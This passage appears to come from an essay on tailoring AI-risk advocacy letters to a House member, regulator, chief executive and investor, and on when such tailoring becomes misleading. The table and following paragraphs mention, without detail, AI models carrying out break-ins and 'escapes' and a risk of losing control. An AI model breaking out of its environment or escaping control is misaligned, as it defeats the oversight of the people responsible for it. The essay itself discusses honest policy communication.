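| Listener | Decision horizon | What the letter adds | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| House member | The vote in seven weeks | Voters have heard about the July break-in, and members of both parties want answers | Write to OpenAI with a deadline for its reply, and promise to support an incident-reporting bill next year |
| Regulator | Two or three years in the post | The next escape could hit a hospital or a bank, and people will ask what the agency had prepared | Name the sign that would make the agency act, who will check for it and which existing power applies |
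| Chief executive | The funding round in a few months | An escape during the round could frighten investors | Let outside testers finish before setting a release date, and tell investors so before they sign |
| Investor | The fund's ten-year life | The estimate covers the same ten years as the fund | Ask for the safety plan and test results, and count safety work as progress towards the next round |

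Each request fits within the listener's horizon, and people had already done or proposed similar things. Casar, a Democratic House member, had given Anthropic until 15 September to answer questions about break-ins by its models. After Coxon resigned, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that an honest Anthropic would have to include the risk in its filing for a stock-market listing, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic later included it in the filing.

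None of the four requests would prevent loss of control, and each letter should admit that. The chief executive's letter is probably the weakest, since a rival could gain from any delay. Nobody has tested letters like these on their intended readers, but the experiment in which researchers emailed about 7,300 state legislators shows that such a test is possible.

### When adapting a message becomes misleading

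The easiest mistake is to apply a probability to the wrong period. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. If the letter told the House member that there was a 10% chance of extinction by January 2029, when the next term ends, it would overstate the risk about fourfold, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the ten years. An adviser who thinks the next two years are more dangerous should cite someone who has said so, such as Christiano, rather than apply Hubinger's number to a shorter period. Leaving out the experts who disagree would also mislead, particularly if only the least informed listener got that version.

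Hiding the reason for a request is harder to judge. Whittlestone says a measure must "genuinely" serve the stated goal, and rejects introducing safety policies under "false pretenses". CeSIA's head describes a joint submission from about ten groups that did not name a single risk, although most of the groups had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. They feared that officials would stop reading if they disagreed with any risk it named. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. Keeping extinction out of a first meeting seems fair if the measure is worth adopting for the reason the adviser gives. It becomes misleading if the official would decide differently after learning the adviser's main reason.

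*On Using Crises to Shift Political Will for AI* advises campaigners to amplify incidents that would justify the policies they already prefer. Pointing to a relevant incident is ordinary advocacy, but campaigners who publicise only frightening incidents and keep quiet when safeguards work give officials a false picture of how often AI goes wrong. In the model of two competing laboratories, selecting evidence this way destroyed a rival's trust.

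*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also observes that an incident can change policy if people merely believe AI caused it. That is probably true, but encouraging the belief without evidence would be dishonest. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A campaigner who blamed AI anyway might get attention, but would have raised a false alarm if investigators later found that people had carried out the attack without it.

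A practical check is whether all four listeners could read each other's letters without feeling deceived. They may well see them, since investors talk to chief executives and congressional staff talk to regulators. A House member who finds that a colleague received a different probability has good reason to distrust both letters.
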